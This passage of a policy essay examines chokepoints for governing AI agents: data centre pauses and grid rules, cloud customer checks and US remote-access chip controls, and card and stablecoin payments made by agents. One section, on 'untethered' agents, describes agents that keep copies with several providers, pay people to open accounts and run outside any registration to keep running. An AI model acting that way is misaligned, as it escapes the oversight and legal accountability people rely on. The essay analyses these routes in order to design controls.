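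Texas, which had courted the industry, regulated data centres through their connection to the grid. In August Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre in the connection process before any project moved forward. The Office of the Texas Governor warned in *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) that the state would refuse to connect any project that did not comply. Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026) reported an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that the audit could cost developers up to $15 billion.

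The Texas pause may be short. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). By mid-November the state's environmental regulators were reviewing data centre permits again (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

According to the law firm Linklaters, the audit covers topics including subsidies, water, reliance on the grid and ownership. The ownership question is closer to a know-your-customer rule than anything in New York's order. But it identifies who owns the building, and an agent's principal is usually a customer of one of that owner's customers.

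### Orders to connect

Regulation can also speed up construction. In June 2026 FERC, the federal regulator that once made utilities buy power from small generators, issued six orders on connecting very large electricity users to the grid. One was to PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that from data centres.

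In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC found that PJM's rules appeared unjust and unreasonable because they had no proper process for large new customers. It gave PJM and its transmission companies 60 days to defend the rules or explain how to fix them, and gave PJM 30 days to report how it would secure enough generation. FERC suggested treating new customers of 50 MW or more as large, the same threshold New York had chosen for restricting data centres.

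FERC's main requests to PJM included a clear application process, protection for other customers, and clear terms for power plants that serve a large user nearby. If a utility builds a $200 million line for a data centre that never opens, and there is no binding agreement, other customers pay for the line through their bills. FERC therefore wants a standard contract that makes the large user's side cover such costs.

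The third was a service for flexible users, who agree to draw less power when supply is short. This can let a grid serve much more new demand. Suppose a grid can supply 150 GW and other customers need 148 GW in the worst hour of the year. It has room for only 2 GW of new demand that never switches off. But if other customers need more than 140 GW for only 60 hours a year, the grid can serve 10 GW of data centres that agree to stop during those hours.

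Some grid operators had started this work before June. FERC praised the Southwest Power Pool, which covers part of the central United States, for new procedures for large users, including a conditional service. PJM was already working on rules for data centres built beside power plants, but had proposed none for stand-alone data centres.

Texas makes some flexibility compulsory. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, imposes disclosure duties on users of 75 MW or more and requires them to cut their use when the grid needs it (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). These cuts take effect within hours instead of years. They still wouldn't make a good emergency stop for AI agents, because a data centre can switch to its backup generators and an operator that has to shut down some machines can move the work to another state.

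FERC can't issue a state environmental permit for a data centre, and New York can't change PJM's rules. Even if federal policy speeds up grid connections, states and counties can still refuse permits, so a developer may get a grid connection but no permission to build.

### What the pauses have stopped so far

Cancellations have risen quickly. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that local opposition ended at least 25 American projects in 2025, compared with six in 2024. They would have used 4.7 GW. In 2026 the pace picked up:

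- In the first quarter, opposition matched the whole of 2025, according to a report by the research firm Data Center Watch that Fortune (2026) describes. Fortune's example is a 250 MW project in North Carolina, whose developer withdrew after changes to zoning rules delayed it.
- In the second quarter, opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, as TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports from the same firm's data.
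- In the third quarter, opposition stopped 16 projects, up from seven a year earlier. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, takes this count from Relae, a climate company. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, puts the halted investment at $64 billion.

These counts come from different trackers, and a delayed project is a much smaller loss than a cancelled one, so adding them up would be misleading. The counts are also small compared with the industry's growth. S&P Global's figures imply that data centres will need about 18 GW more from utilities in 2026 than in 2025. The 4.7 GW cancelled in 2025 is about a quarter of that, and those sites would probably have opened over several years. The trackers also don't show how many developers moved their projects to another county.

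Political opposition is only one cause of delay. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the large data centres due worldwide in 2026 would be late because of power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, according to Latitude Media. Only 5 GW of the 16 GW planned for the year was under construction in February. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual sites, disputes claims that half of the American projects due in 2026 are in trouble. It agrees that some projects have been delayed or cancelled, but finds others on time.

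So far the pauses have mostly delayed construction or moved it elsewhere. The formal statewide pauses are too recent to have reduced anyone's computing power, because a site that applied in July 2026 would not have opened before late 2027 even without a pause.

### Halting construction until Congress acts

New York and Texas were worried about electricity. The most prominent proposal to regulate AI itself by restricting construction is the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026. It would stop new AI data centres across the country until Congress passed safeguards.

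| | Executive Order 62 | New York's bill | The federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size covered | 50 MW or more | 20 MW or more for the pause | Over 20 MW with powerful or liquid-cooled racks, plus sites that develop or run AI at scale |
| What stops | Some state environmental permits | State permits | New AI data centres |
| How long | Until the state finishes its review | One year | Until Congress passes AI laws |
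| In December 2026 | In force | Awaiting the governor | Not enacted |

The sponsors argue that AI is changing faster than Congress can respond. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the pause as a way to "give democracy a chance to catch up". Construction could resume once laws ensured that AI was safe, that workers shared the gains and that data centres did not raise electricity prices or harm communities. The sponsors also cite AI leaders who have said they would support slowing down, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. But both men's support depended on other countries or companies slowing down too, and a pause on American construction doesn't meet that condition.

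The bill would try to address this by banning exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, so that companies could not build the same data centres abroad with American hardware.

The political idea behind the moratorium is sound. At the moment, an AI company that dislikes a proposed safety law can lobby for delay without losing anything. Under a moratorium, delay would keep it from building new data centres, so it would have a reason to want Congress to pass something. But a Congress with enough votes for the moratorium would probably have enough votes for at least some of the safeguards. The moratorium adds most if members agree that something must be done but can't agree on what.

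The critics mainly reply that Congress should write the safeguards. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, the policy advocate Nat Purser, who shares many of Sanders's concerns, compares the moratorium to a double bank shot in pool because it regulates buildings to limit computing power and thereby slow the growth of AI's abilities. Purser would rather protect employees who report dangers and fund a stronger safety institute to test the most advanced models.

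Purser also objects to how much the bill bundles. Construction could not resume until Congress provided for government review of AI products before release, as well as measures on job losses, subsidies, union labour and a community veto over data centres. A senator who wanted safety tests but not union rules could not vote to end the pause on safety grounds alone. The export ban would also require other countries to adopt American priorities on labour as well as on AI safety.

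Another weakness is that the bill defines an AI data centre partly by its power and by how much electricity each rack of servers uses. Purser notes that ordinary cloud and business data centres can have the same features, and that AI accounted for only about a quarter of data centre workloads in 2025. Better drafting could help a little, but a building inspector can't see which programs the servers run.

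Brookings makes the more practical objection that pauses won't slow projects already under way and achieve little unless officials use the time to gather data, make companies disclose more and negotiate with them. It also reports that the bill has gained little support in Congress, partly because members worry about falling behind China. However, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, has since called for a national moratorium.

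One reader's reply to Purser defends the bill as coalition building. People who come to a meeting because they are worried about electricity costs may hear about AI safety for the first time, from politicians who take that worry seriously. This could happen even if the bill never passes. Purser fears the bill could instead turn AI safety into a left-wing cause just when it needs support from both parties.

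A moratorium on new data centres might also fail to slow AI development, because a company could still move its existing chips from serving customers to training a stronger model. A cap on the size of training runs, like the one in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would limit such training directly. But a moratorium is much easier to check, because anyone can see a building site, while a training run is visible mainly to the company doing it.

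### Where blocked projects can go

Data centres are easier to move than roads or radio audiences. A user in New York hardly notices whether an agent runs on servers in New York or Ohio, so a state that refuses a data centre loses the tax revenue and avoids the noise, but its residents can still use the agents.

Purser cites Singapore, which paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022 over energy and land. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Some of that investment would have happened anyway, because Singapore is small and demand in its neighbours was growing, but the pause didn't stop data centre growth in the region. Purser adds that a country which pushes data centres abroad loses the influence that comes with hosting them.

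A national pause would stop developers from avoiding restrictions by moving projects to another state, which is their easiest option. Moving abroad takes longer and depends on chips that the United States can partly control, as the next section discusses.

Some developers try to avoid the grid by generating their own power. That would get around a refusal to connect, as in Texas, but not New York's order, because gas turbines need air permits from the same environmental department. On-site generation can also move the harm closer to neighbours. Brookings describes opposition to turbines at a Memphis site run by Elon Musk's xAI, where the civil rights group NAACP has sued.

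On-site power doesn't guarantee speed either. SemiAnalysis had flagged a permitting impasse at a site for the software company Oracle months before the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy became involved. SemiAnalysis now expects a delay until 2029.

### What a power limit does to agents

All of these pauses let existing data centres keep running. Suppose data centre capacity would otherwise grow 28% a year, and a national pause delays all growth by one year, with no displacement. Once the projects already under way are finished, capacity would be about 22% lower than it would have been without the pause. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given task every year, as in the earlier example about thresholds, they would make up for the lost capacity in a little over four months.

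A longer pause would slow growth more. That might be worthwhile to someone mainly worried about how soon much stronger models arrive, since the largest training runs need the most new capacity. But the same buildings handle both training and everyday use, so a permit office can't limit one without limiting the other.

Limiting data centres would affect agents mainly by raising the price of computing. Suppose a fraudster's agent sends 3,000 false invoices using $20 of computing power, and 30 recipients pay $400 each. If scarcity doubles the price of computing, the fraudster makes $11,960 instead of $11,980. A local history society that planned to spend $20 on an agent to sort 3,000 old letters might give up if the price rose to $40. A shortage removes the uses that people will pay least for, and fraud often isn't one of them.

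The leverage formula gives the same answer. Hardly any harmful use of agents needs data centres that haven't been built yet, so leverage is close to zero however well the gatekeeper does its job.

Permits and connection requests produce useful records. New York now knows how much power has been requested for large data centres, and Texas is collecting the names of their owners. An AI regulator could start with such records to find the largest sites to inspect. To find out who is using the computers inside, it would have to ask the companies that rent them out.

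## Cloud computing and chips

Most AI agents run on computers rented from cloud providers. Unlike an electricity company, a cloud provider can check who a customer is, watch for unusual patterns in how heavily its machines are used, and suspend one account without affecting any others.

The program that directs an agent calls a model repeatedly and acts on its replies, and it can run on any laptop. Someone who runs it at home usually pays an AI company for each call, and the AI company may rent servers from a cloud provider. The AI company is then the cloud provider's customer, and only the AI company can link the agent to a person.

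### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for using cloud providers as gatekeepers. It proposes that providers protect models from theft, keep records of who used how much computing power, verify what customers tell regulators, and cut off customers who break the rules. Airlines and banks already do similar work when they check passengers' identities or watch for laundered money. The cloud providers' duties would add to those of AI developers, not replace them.

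Providers already hold billing details and basic data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell a large training run from the everyday running of a model, and to measure how much computing power each used. It isn't enough to show what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. A provider would need access to the customer's code and data to learn that, unless further research produces ways for customers to prove such facts without revealing anything else.

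The same limit applies to agents, because writing fake invoices uses chips in much the same way as writing real ones. A provider can notice a customer whose use jumps a hundredfold overnight, but many honest businesses also grow quickly.

Heim and colleagues' proposal covers customers who build or run the most advanced models on a large scale, but not services that sell access to a ready-made model. This keeps the burden off small customers, but most people use agents through those services. Reaching those users would take a separate duty on the AI companies that sell the access.

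### Checking who the customer is

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud firms. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the rule would require American providers and their foreign resellers to verify customers' identities, much as banks do, and would let the department bar or restrict certain foreign users. Providers would also have to report any foreigner they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls, presented the draft as a warning to foreign hackers who used American cloud services.

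The draft was aimed at foreign customers, but a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them. It also defined cloud services very broadly. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that it would have covered content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors, and services that look up web addresses. Such a firm may have a huge number of customers and run no AI for any of them.

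The duty to report training runs came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Heim and colleagues had wanted to extend customer checks to Americans who used enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Later federal rules and bills on cloud customers have mostly concerned Chinese companies that rent chips they aren't allowed to buy.

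Identity checks would help less against fraud than in enforcing export controls, because a fraudster can register a shell company and pass the check, as some robocallers did on the telephone network. Investigators would still have a name and a payment method to start from.

### Renting what you can't buy

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that export controls did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could therefore lawfully rent the same chip in a data centre in Malaysia.

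To close the gap, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 (text in the Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would let the government extend export controls to remote use that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The think tank IAPS supports the idea but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026).

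A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would be less demanding for providers. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) reports that the bill would let cloud firms voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. A provider that earns money from a suspicious customer has little reason to do so unless reporting gives it some protection.

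The Bureau of Industry and Security has used its power over chips to regulate remote access to them. In January 2026 it eased its policy on selling some chips to China, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires buyers to check their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and exporters to list remote users when they apply for a licence.

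A much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the sender knows the data centre will supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Exporters and data centres have to investigate who owns their customers. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

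The rule regulates cloud firms through their hardware, as the FCC once regulated radio networks through their stations. It still applies after the chips are sold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre that bought its chips for another purpose needs a licence if it later starts serving customers the rule covers above the threshold.

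BIS took some precautions against displacement. An exporter now needs a licence to send chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer's parent company is American and the exporter files reports. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had already come under suspicion over selling Chinese firms remote access, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

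The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide chip licensing scheme that the government had never enforced. The repeal also ended the scheme's export control on certain model weights.

### How much computing power the threshold allows

The November rule applies above a total processing performance, or TPP, of 12 million. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's H200 chip has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold.

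That is small for training. Chips usually run well below their top speed, so suppose these run at 40% of it, or 3 × 10^17 operations a second. A training run of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would take them about 13 months. A run of 10^26 would take more than ten years. To train a leading model this way, a Chinese developer would need far more chips than the chip threshold allows.

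The allowance is large for running a finished model. A server with eight H200 chips uses about 1% of it, so a data centre could rent 94 such servers to Chinese companies without needing a licence under this part of the rule. If each server could run 50 agents at once, together they could run 4,700 agents around the clock.

BIS counts linked data centres as one, so a firm can't stay under the threshold just by spreading a large job across several connected sites. But the law firm Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest, which is natural advice when a rule has a threshold.

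The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products an online shop displays. This spares a harmless use, but somebody then has to check what the chips are doing. If Heim and colleagues are right, it is feasible to tell a training run from everyday use. Telling a recommender from a chatbot may be harder, since both mostly handle many small requests.

### Agents with no traceable owner

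Customer checks depend on there being a customer behind the agent. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (August 2026), Cowen and Pearson asked what the law could do when there isn't one. They call an agent untethered if nobody can trace its actions to a person or institution that the law can hold responsible. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face were not untethered, because Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI.

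An agent could become untethered in several ways. Some people release agents on purpose, and some platforms already offer agents with no activity logs and no off switch. An owner might die, live in a country such as North Korea, or hide behind a shell company. An agent might also start a chain of other agents so long that nobody could connect the last one to the first one's owner.

Cowen and Pearson's answer has four steps:

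1. No one can order an untethered agent to do anything, so the legal duty falls on those who deal with it, starting with the companies that sell it computing power.
2. An agent that wants service has to register and present a digital credential when it acts.
3. To register, it has to hold assets that a court can seize if it causes harm.
4. Companies refuse service to an agent that can't show a registration, or risk liability for what it does.

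The last step comes from the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who borrows it from the law of the sea. Every ship is supposed to sail under some country's flag. A ship without one is stateless, and that alone is grounds for enforcement. Under Rajagopalan's scheme, any provider could likewise turn away an unregistered agent. Maritime law also lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a debt when the owner is bankrupt or unknown. An agent's software may be worth nothing at auction, since anyone with a copy can make another, so the agent has to put up something else of value.

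Cowen and Pearson compare the asset requirement to bank capital rules, which make a bank more careful by putting its own money at risk. The comparison depends on the agent caring about money. Cowen and Pearson think most agents would, because even one that only wanted to read Proust all day would have to pay for the computing power.

How much money an agent must have at stake to be deterred from cheating depends on its chance of getting caught. Suppose a dishonest shortcut would earn an agent $2,000, with a one in ten chance of a fine. The fine must exceed $20,000 to make the shortcut unprofitable on average, so an agent with only $5,000 to lose would take it. If the chance is one in a hundred, the agent needs more than $200,000 at stake. The lower chance may be more realistic, since a United Nations report cited by Cowen and Pearson found that authorities seize less than 1% of laundered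 criminal money.

Few honest agents could post $200,000, and requiring that much would push them towards operating unregistered. Cowen and Pearson suggest insurance as an alternative, much as drivers carry insurance instead of keeping enough cash to pay for a five-car crash. But insurers base their prices on a customer's history, and an agent might be able to escape a bad record by taking a new identity.

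### What Cowen and Pearson doubt

They present the scheme as a thought experiment and don't recommend it. They concede that enforcement would miss agents that run on privately owned hardware, use stolen credentials or find a provider that ignores the rules. The agents it caught would be "mostly law-abiding to begin with". In a footnote they add that checks on computing power might work only while a small number of firms own most of it.

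A second doubt is that an agent must have money to register, but isn't supposed to be able to earn any until it does. Unless somebody lends it the money, an agent that turns up with enough has already shown that it can operate outside the system. Cowen and Pearson reply that money earned outside is hard to use, because the agent can't buy property or enforce a contract with it, so most agents would still choose to register. That seems right for an agent that wants to run a business, but one that just wants to keep running needs only a server and somebody willing to take its money.

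An AI agent could also pay a person to open an account for it. The person would then be legally responsible for harm they couldn't afford to pay for, and the agent could hire someone else.

Cowen and Pearson also worry about what would happen if the approach succeeded. Fines can make wrongdoing seem like an ordinary expense, so an agent that had avoided fraud on principle might start to calculate whether fraud was profitable. And if assets bring power, the agents that care most about money would end up with the most power.

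The stateless ship is a weaker model for AI agents than it looks, because a ship needs a harbour big enough to hold it and can be in only one at a time. An agent can keep copies with ten providers, so refusals from nine have little effect on it if the tenth accepts.

### A small fee on everything

The economist James Broughel supports the general approach of enforcing the law through intermediaries. Operation Choke Point gave it a bad name, but he thinks the problem was that officials targeted lawful businesses that no statute let them pursue directly. A defensible scheme would target conduct that nobody defends, and would do so openly and through law. Where there is no owner to fine or jail, the intermediary may be the only party the law can reach.

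This answers the complaint about secrecy well, but the complaint about over-blocking less well. The online gambling rule was public law, and banks still blocked payments to licensed casinos.

Broughel also proposes that compute providers and payment companies collect a small tax on each transaction an agent makes. Spam exists because sending a message costs almost nothing, so a one-cent charge would end it without anyone having to decide which messages were spam. Email had no central place to collect such a charge, but agents' transactions already pass through companies that send bills.

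A fee of a penny per message would stop a campaign that sends ten million messages to earn $20,000, because the fee would come to $100,000. It wouldn't stop the fraudster in the previous section, who spent $20 on computing power to send 3,000 false invoices and collected $12,000. The fee would add only $30 to that fraudster's costs. It would have to reach about $4 an invoice to wipe out the profit, and an honest firm sending 3,000 invoices would then pay $12,000 too.

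The fee is a capacity control, so it stops the activities that earn least per transaction. It would stop most spam, but also a student's project that reads 200,000 public web pages, which would cost $2,000 if each page counted as a transaction. Legislators would have to define a transaction, but a compute provider sees calls to a model, not invoices or web pages.

Broughel accepts that some agents would escape the scheme, as some money launderers escape the banking rules, and would judge it by whether it improves behaviour at the margin. Broughel also concedes that if fully untethered agents become common, the scheme will mostly fail to reach them.

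### How hard it is to find another provider

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sold a little over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure services in 2025, by Synergy Research Group's estimate. That is more concentrated than most industries, but less so than banking for spammers, where three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods. Many smaller firms, including some that specialise in renting out AI chips, sell the rest.

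Small customers can also switch providers easily. Computing power for an agent is more like spammers' web servers, which they could replace on demand, than like their bank accounts, which were harder to replace. A customer who needs 20,000 linked chips would struggle to replace its provider because few others offer that many, but a customer who needs eight has a wide choice.

### From a rented cluster to one machine

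Someone who runs a model on their own hardware does not need a cloud provider. But the strongest models are currently too big for most people's computers, mainly because a computer has to hold a model's parameters in memory to run it at a useful speed.

Suppose a capable agent needs an open-weight model with two trillion parameters. The parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes (GB) when stored at four bits each. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs 13 of them, which in practice means renting two linked servers with eight chips each. A fraudster who wants to own one machine might buy a workstation with 128 GB of memory, of which about 100 GB is free for the parameters, so the model would have to be ten times smaller to fit.

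*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The estimate is for training, and memory needs may not fall as fast. By a common rule of thumb, the number of parameters grows with the square root of the computing power used in training, so a model that takes a sixth of the computing power to train has about 2.4 times fewer parameters. The table shows how much memory the same ability would need at each rate.

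| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory need falls sixfold a year | 1,000 GB | 167 GB | 28 GB | 5 GB |
| Memory need falls 2.4-fold a year | 1,000 GB | 408 GB | 167 GB | 68 GB |

The model fits on the workstation after about 15 months at the faster rate and about two and a half years at the slower one. The wait could be longer, because somebody also has to train and publish the smaller model.

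The workstation would be slow, but a lone fraudster doesn't need much speed. At ten words a second, 3,000 invoices of 300 words each would take 25 hours. If planning the work made the agent write ten times as many words in total, the job would take a little over ten days.

By then the best models would still need large clusters, and defenders of banks and computer networks could rent them. This would help against attacks that succeed only by outdoing the defence, such as breaking into a well-run company, but not much against a fake invoice, which works as long as a busy office worker pays it.

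### Training and everyday use

The leverage formula, again with invented numbers, illustrates how much more control cloud providers have over training than over everyday use. Suppose 95 of every 100 forbidden training runs need rented or controlled chips, providers catch 80% of those, and a quarter of the ones caught go ahead elsewhere. The rule prevents 57 runs. Now suppose 75 of every 100 harmful uses of agents run on rented machines, providers catch 30% of those, and two-thirds of the ones caught find another way. The rule prevents about 7 uses. If cheaper hardware moves a third of the rented uses onto private machines, the rule prevents 5.

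A cloud provider can act most effectively against harmful agents once somebody else has identified the harm. If a bank reports that one account sent 3,000 false invoices, the AI company or its cloud provider can trace the account, suspend it and hand over the records. That would require a quick way for companies to pass on reports and a way for wrongly suspended customers to appeal. None of the American rules or bills on remote access is mainly about either.

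The tighter limit on training also weakens over time. The 760 chips that the November rule allows would need about 13 months for a run of 10^25 operations today. If Ho and colleagues' rate holds, a year from now the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 64 days. To keep the training time at 13 months, BIS would have to cut the threshold to about 130 chips by then, and to about 20 the year after.

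## Payments made by AI agents

A bank can see who is paying whom and how much, and it can often refuse the payment or get the money back, whereas a cloud provider can't tell a false invoice from a real one. An agent that buys something by card uses the same banks and card networks as a human shopper, but the banks built their checks for humans, and agents fail many of them.

*The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes two of the problems with payments by AI agents. Card networks sort online payments into those the buyer makes at the time and those a merchant makes later with the buyer's permission, such as a subscription. If an agent waits two weeks for a price to fall, then buys from a shop its principal has never used, the purchase fits neither category. The buyer's bank may also examine up to 150 details of the purchase, such as how the shopper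 types and where the computer is. An agent in a data centre looks suspicious, so the bank asks for a code sent by text message. The agent can't receive the text, so the purchase fails.

### How an agent pays by card

Visa and Mastercard have built schemes that let an agent identify itself as an agent. Suppose a user wants boots for under $150. Under Visa's scheme, the purchase works roughly like this:

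1. The company that provides the agent registers with Visa and passes its tests before handling real cards.
2. The user adds a card, and Visa issues a token, a substitute card number that only this agent can use. The user confirms with a passkey, which usually means unlocking a phone with a fingerprint or face.
3. The user approves an instruction that sets out the item, the price limit and an expiry date.
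4. The agent visits a shop's website and signs its requests. The shop checks the signature to confirm that Visa has approved the agent, much as a phone company checks a signed call.
5. At the checkout, the provider asks Visa for payment details that match the instruction. If the price is over the limit, the system rejects the purchase. Otherwise the payment goes through the two banks as usual.
6. The provider keeps the order confirmation for at least 120 days in case the user disputes the purchase.

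Visa's developer documentation sets out the registration and approval steps. The expiry date and the 120 days come from Visa's April 2026 rules, as summarised in *The dispute file is the spec*, from the company newsletter TinyFish. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* gives an example of a signed request whose signature expires after an hour and contains a code that works only once, so a thief who copies it can't reuse it.

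Mastercard's Agent Pay works in much the same way. In March 2026, Mastercard and Google added a tamper-resistant record of what the user asked for and what the agent did (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). Each party sees only the details it needs. But FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public rules, unlike Visa's, still didn't mention agents, so disputes over its agent payments depend on older rules for stored cards.

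A record of the user's instruction is more useful when the instruction is specific. It easily settles a dispute about an agent that spent £202 when the limit was £200, but it doesn't help much if the user only asked for "good boots".

Registration also excludes some honest people. To add an agent provider, Visa asks for a company name, a website and either a business number or details of the bank that handles the company's card sales. A hobbyist who writes an agent may have none of these. The hobbyist can still give the agent an ordinary card number, but then Visa may not know that an agent is paying.

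### Paying with stablecoins

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, developed a different system called x402. It uses a response code that the web's designers reserved long ago for "payment required". An agent requests data from a website, the site replies with a price, and the agent signs a payment in stablecoins and gets the data. No human has to take part, and the payment settles at once.

| | Visa's card scheme | x402 with stablecoins |
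|---|---|---|
| What the agent pays with | A substitute card number | A digital wallet |
| Who approves the agent | Visa | Nobody has to |
| Who can block the money | Visa or either bank | The stablecoin's issuer, usually after an official request |
| If the purchase goes wrong | The user can dispute it | The system has no way to reverse it |

The lack of refunds matters more when an agent buys a flight than when it buys a page of data for a cent. For a regulator, the bigger problem is that opening a wallet requires no approval, so a harmful agent can open one as easily as an honest one.

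### Who takes part and how much agents spend

Visa and Mastercard have both processed live agent payments since December 2025, according to *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) by GLEIF, a foundation that manages identity codes for companies. That month Visa said it was working with more than 100 partners, and that more than 20 agents and intermediaries were connecting directly to its platform (TechInformed, *Visa opens one integration for AI agent payments*). In July 2026 Visa announced that agents had made purchases from independent merchants across Europe (Visa, 2026). None of these figures measures how often people let agents pay or how much the agents spend.

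The best available figure for x402 is more than 150 million transactions, reported in Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the notes of a June 2026 meeting of lawyers and payment specialists. Volumes have since fallen substantially, and according to the notes, incentives may have inflated the early numbers. The count also doesn't measure the value of the payments. If the average payment was one cent, 150 million of them would total $1.5 million. The notes add that OpenAI has withdrawn its trial of instant checkout in ChatGPT.

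Rules written now would therefore probably apply mostly to payments that haven't started. Germany's retrofit of solar inverters suggests this is a good time to write them, before hundreds of thousands of systems need changing.

### When an agent buys the wrong thing

American law limits what consumers lose when someone uses their card without permission, typically to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card if they report it properly (Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025)). These limits may not cover an unwanted purchase by an AI agent, because a consumer who tells an agent to shop has given it permission to buy something.

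The law firm alert Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight. The ticket meets every condition the user set, but it leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags, so the user can't realistically make the connection. Who bears the loss depends largely on how the agent paid:

| Method of payment | Starting point under American rules | Who probably bears the loss |
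|---|---|---|
| Debit card or bank transfer | The user authorised it by giving the agent the account details, even if the agent went too far | The user, unless the card network's rules help |
| Credit card | The user can dispute goods or services not accepted or not delivered as agreed | The merchant, if the dispute succeeds |
| Wire transfer | It binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith | The customer |
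| Stablecoin | No right to reverse it | The user |

The user may also have a claim against the agent's provider. Goodwin expects courts to decide such claims case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Banks are poorly placed to help because they may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference.

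American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network (The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*). This gives users a reason to prefer registered agents without a ban on unregistered ones.

Merchants face more risk. A customer who simply dislikes the boots an agent chose has an incentive to claim that they weren't as agreed, and a shop with too many disputes can lose its ability to accept card payments. Large merchants can shift the risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones usually can't, so refusing all agents may be their safest choice.

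### What regulators have done

In November 2026, financial officials on opposite sides of the world raised the same two questions, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026). They asked how banks can stay accountable for the agents they deploy and how banks can tell whether a customer's agent is authorized to move money.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity and authority (PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026)), then published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), financial firms remain responsible for compliance even if another company built the AI, and they should work out how to recognise a customer's agent and what it is allowed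 to do. A technology company whose agent moves money or arranges loans may need FCA authorisation, whatever the company calls itself.

The FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments from agents and what liabilities they would take on. This leaves each bank to set its own policy, and a cautious bank could refuse every agent. The FCA suggests that consumers either approve each purchase or set limits in advance (Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026)).

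The table above lists the US rules, but FBT Gibbons reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rule on debit payments, hasn't directly addressed agents that exceed their instructions. In 2025 the bureau began reconsidering who may access consumers' financial data on their behalf, which will affect which companies can offer shopping agents.

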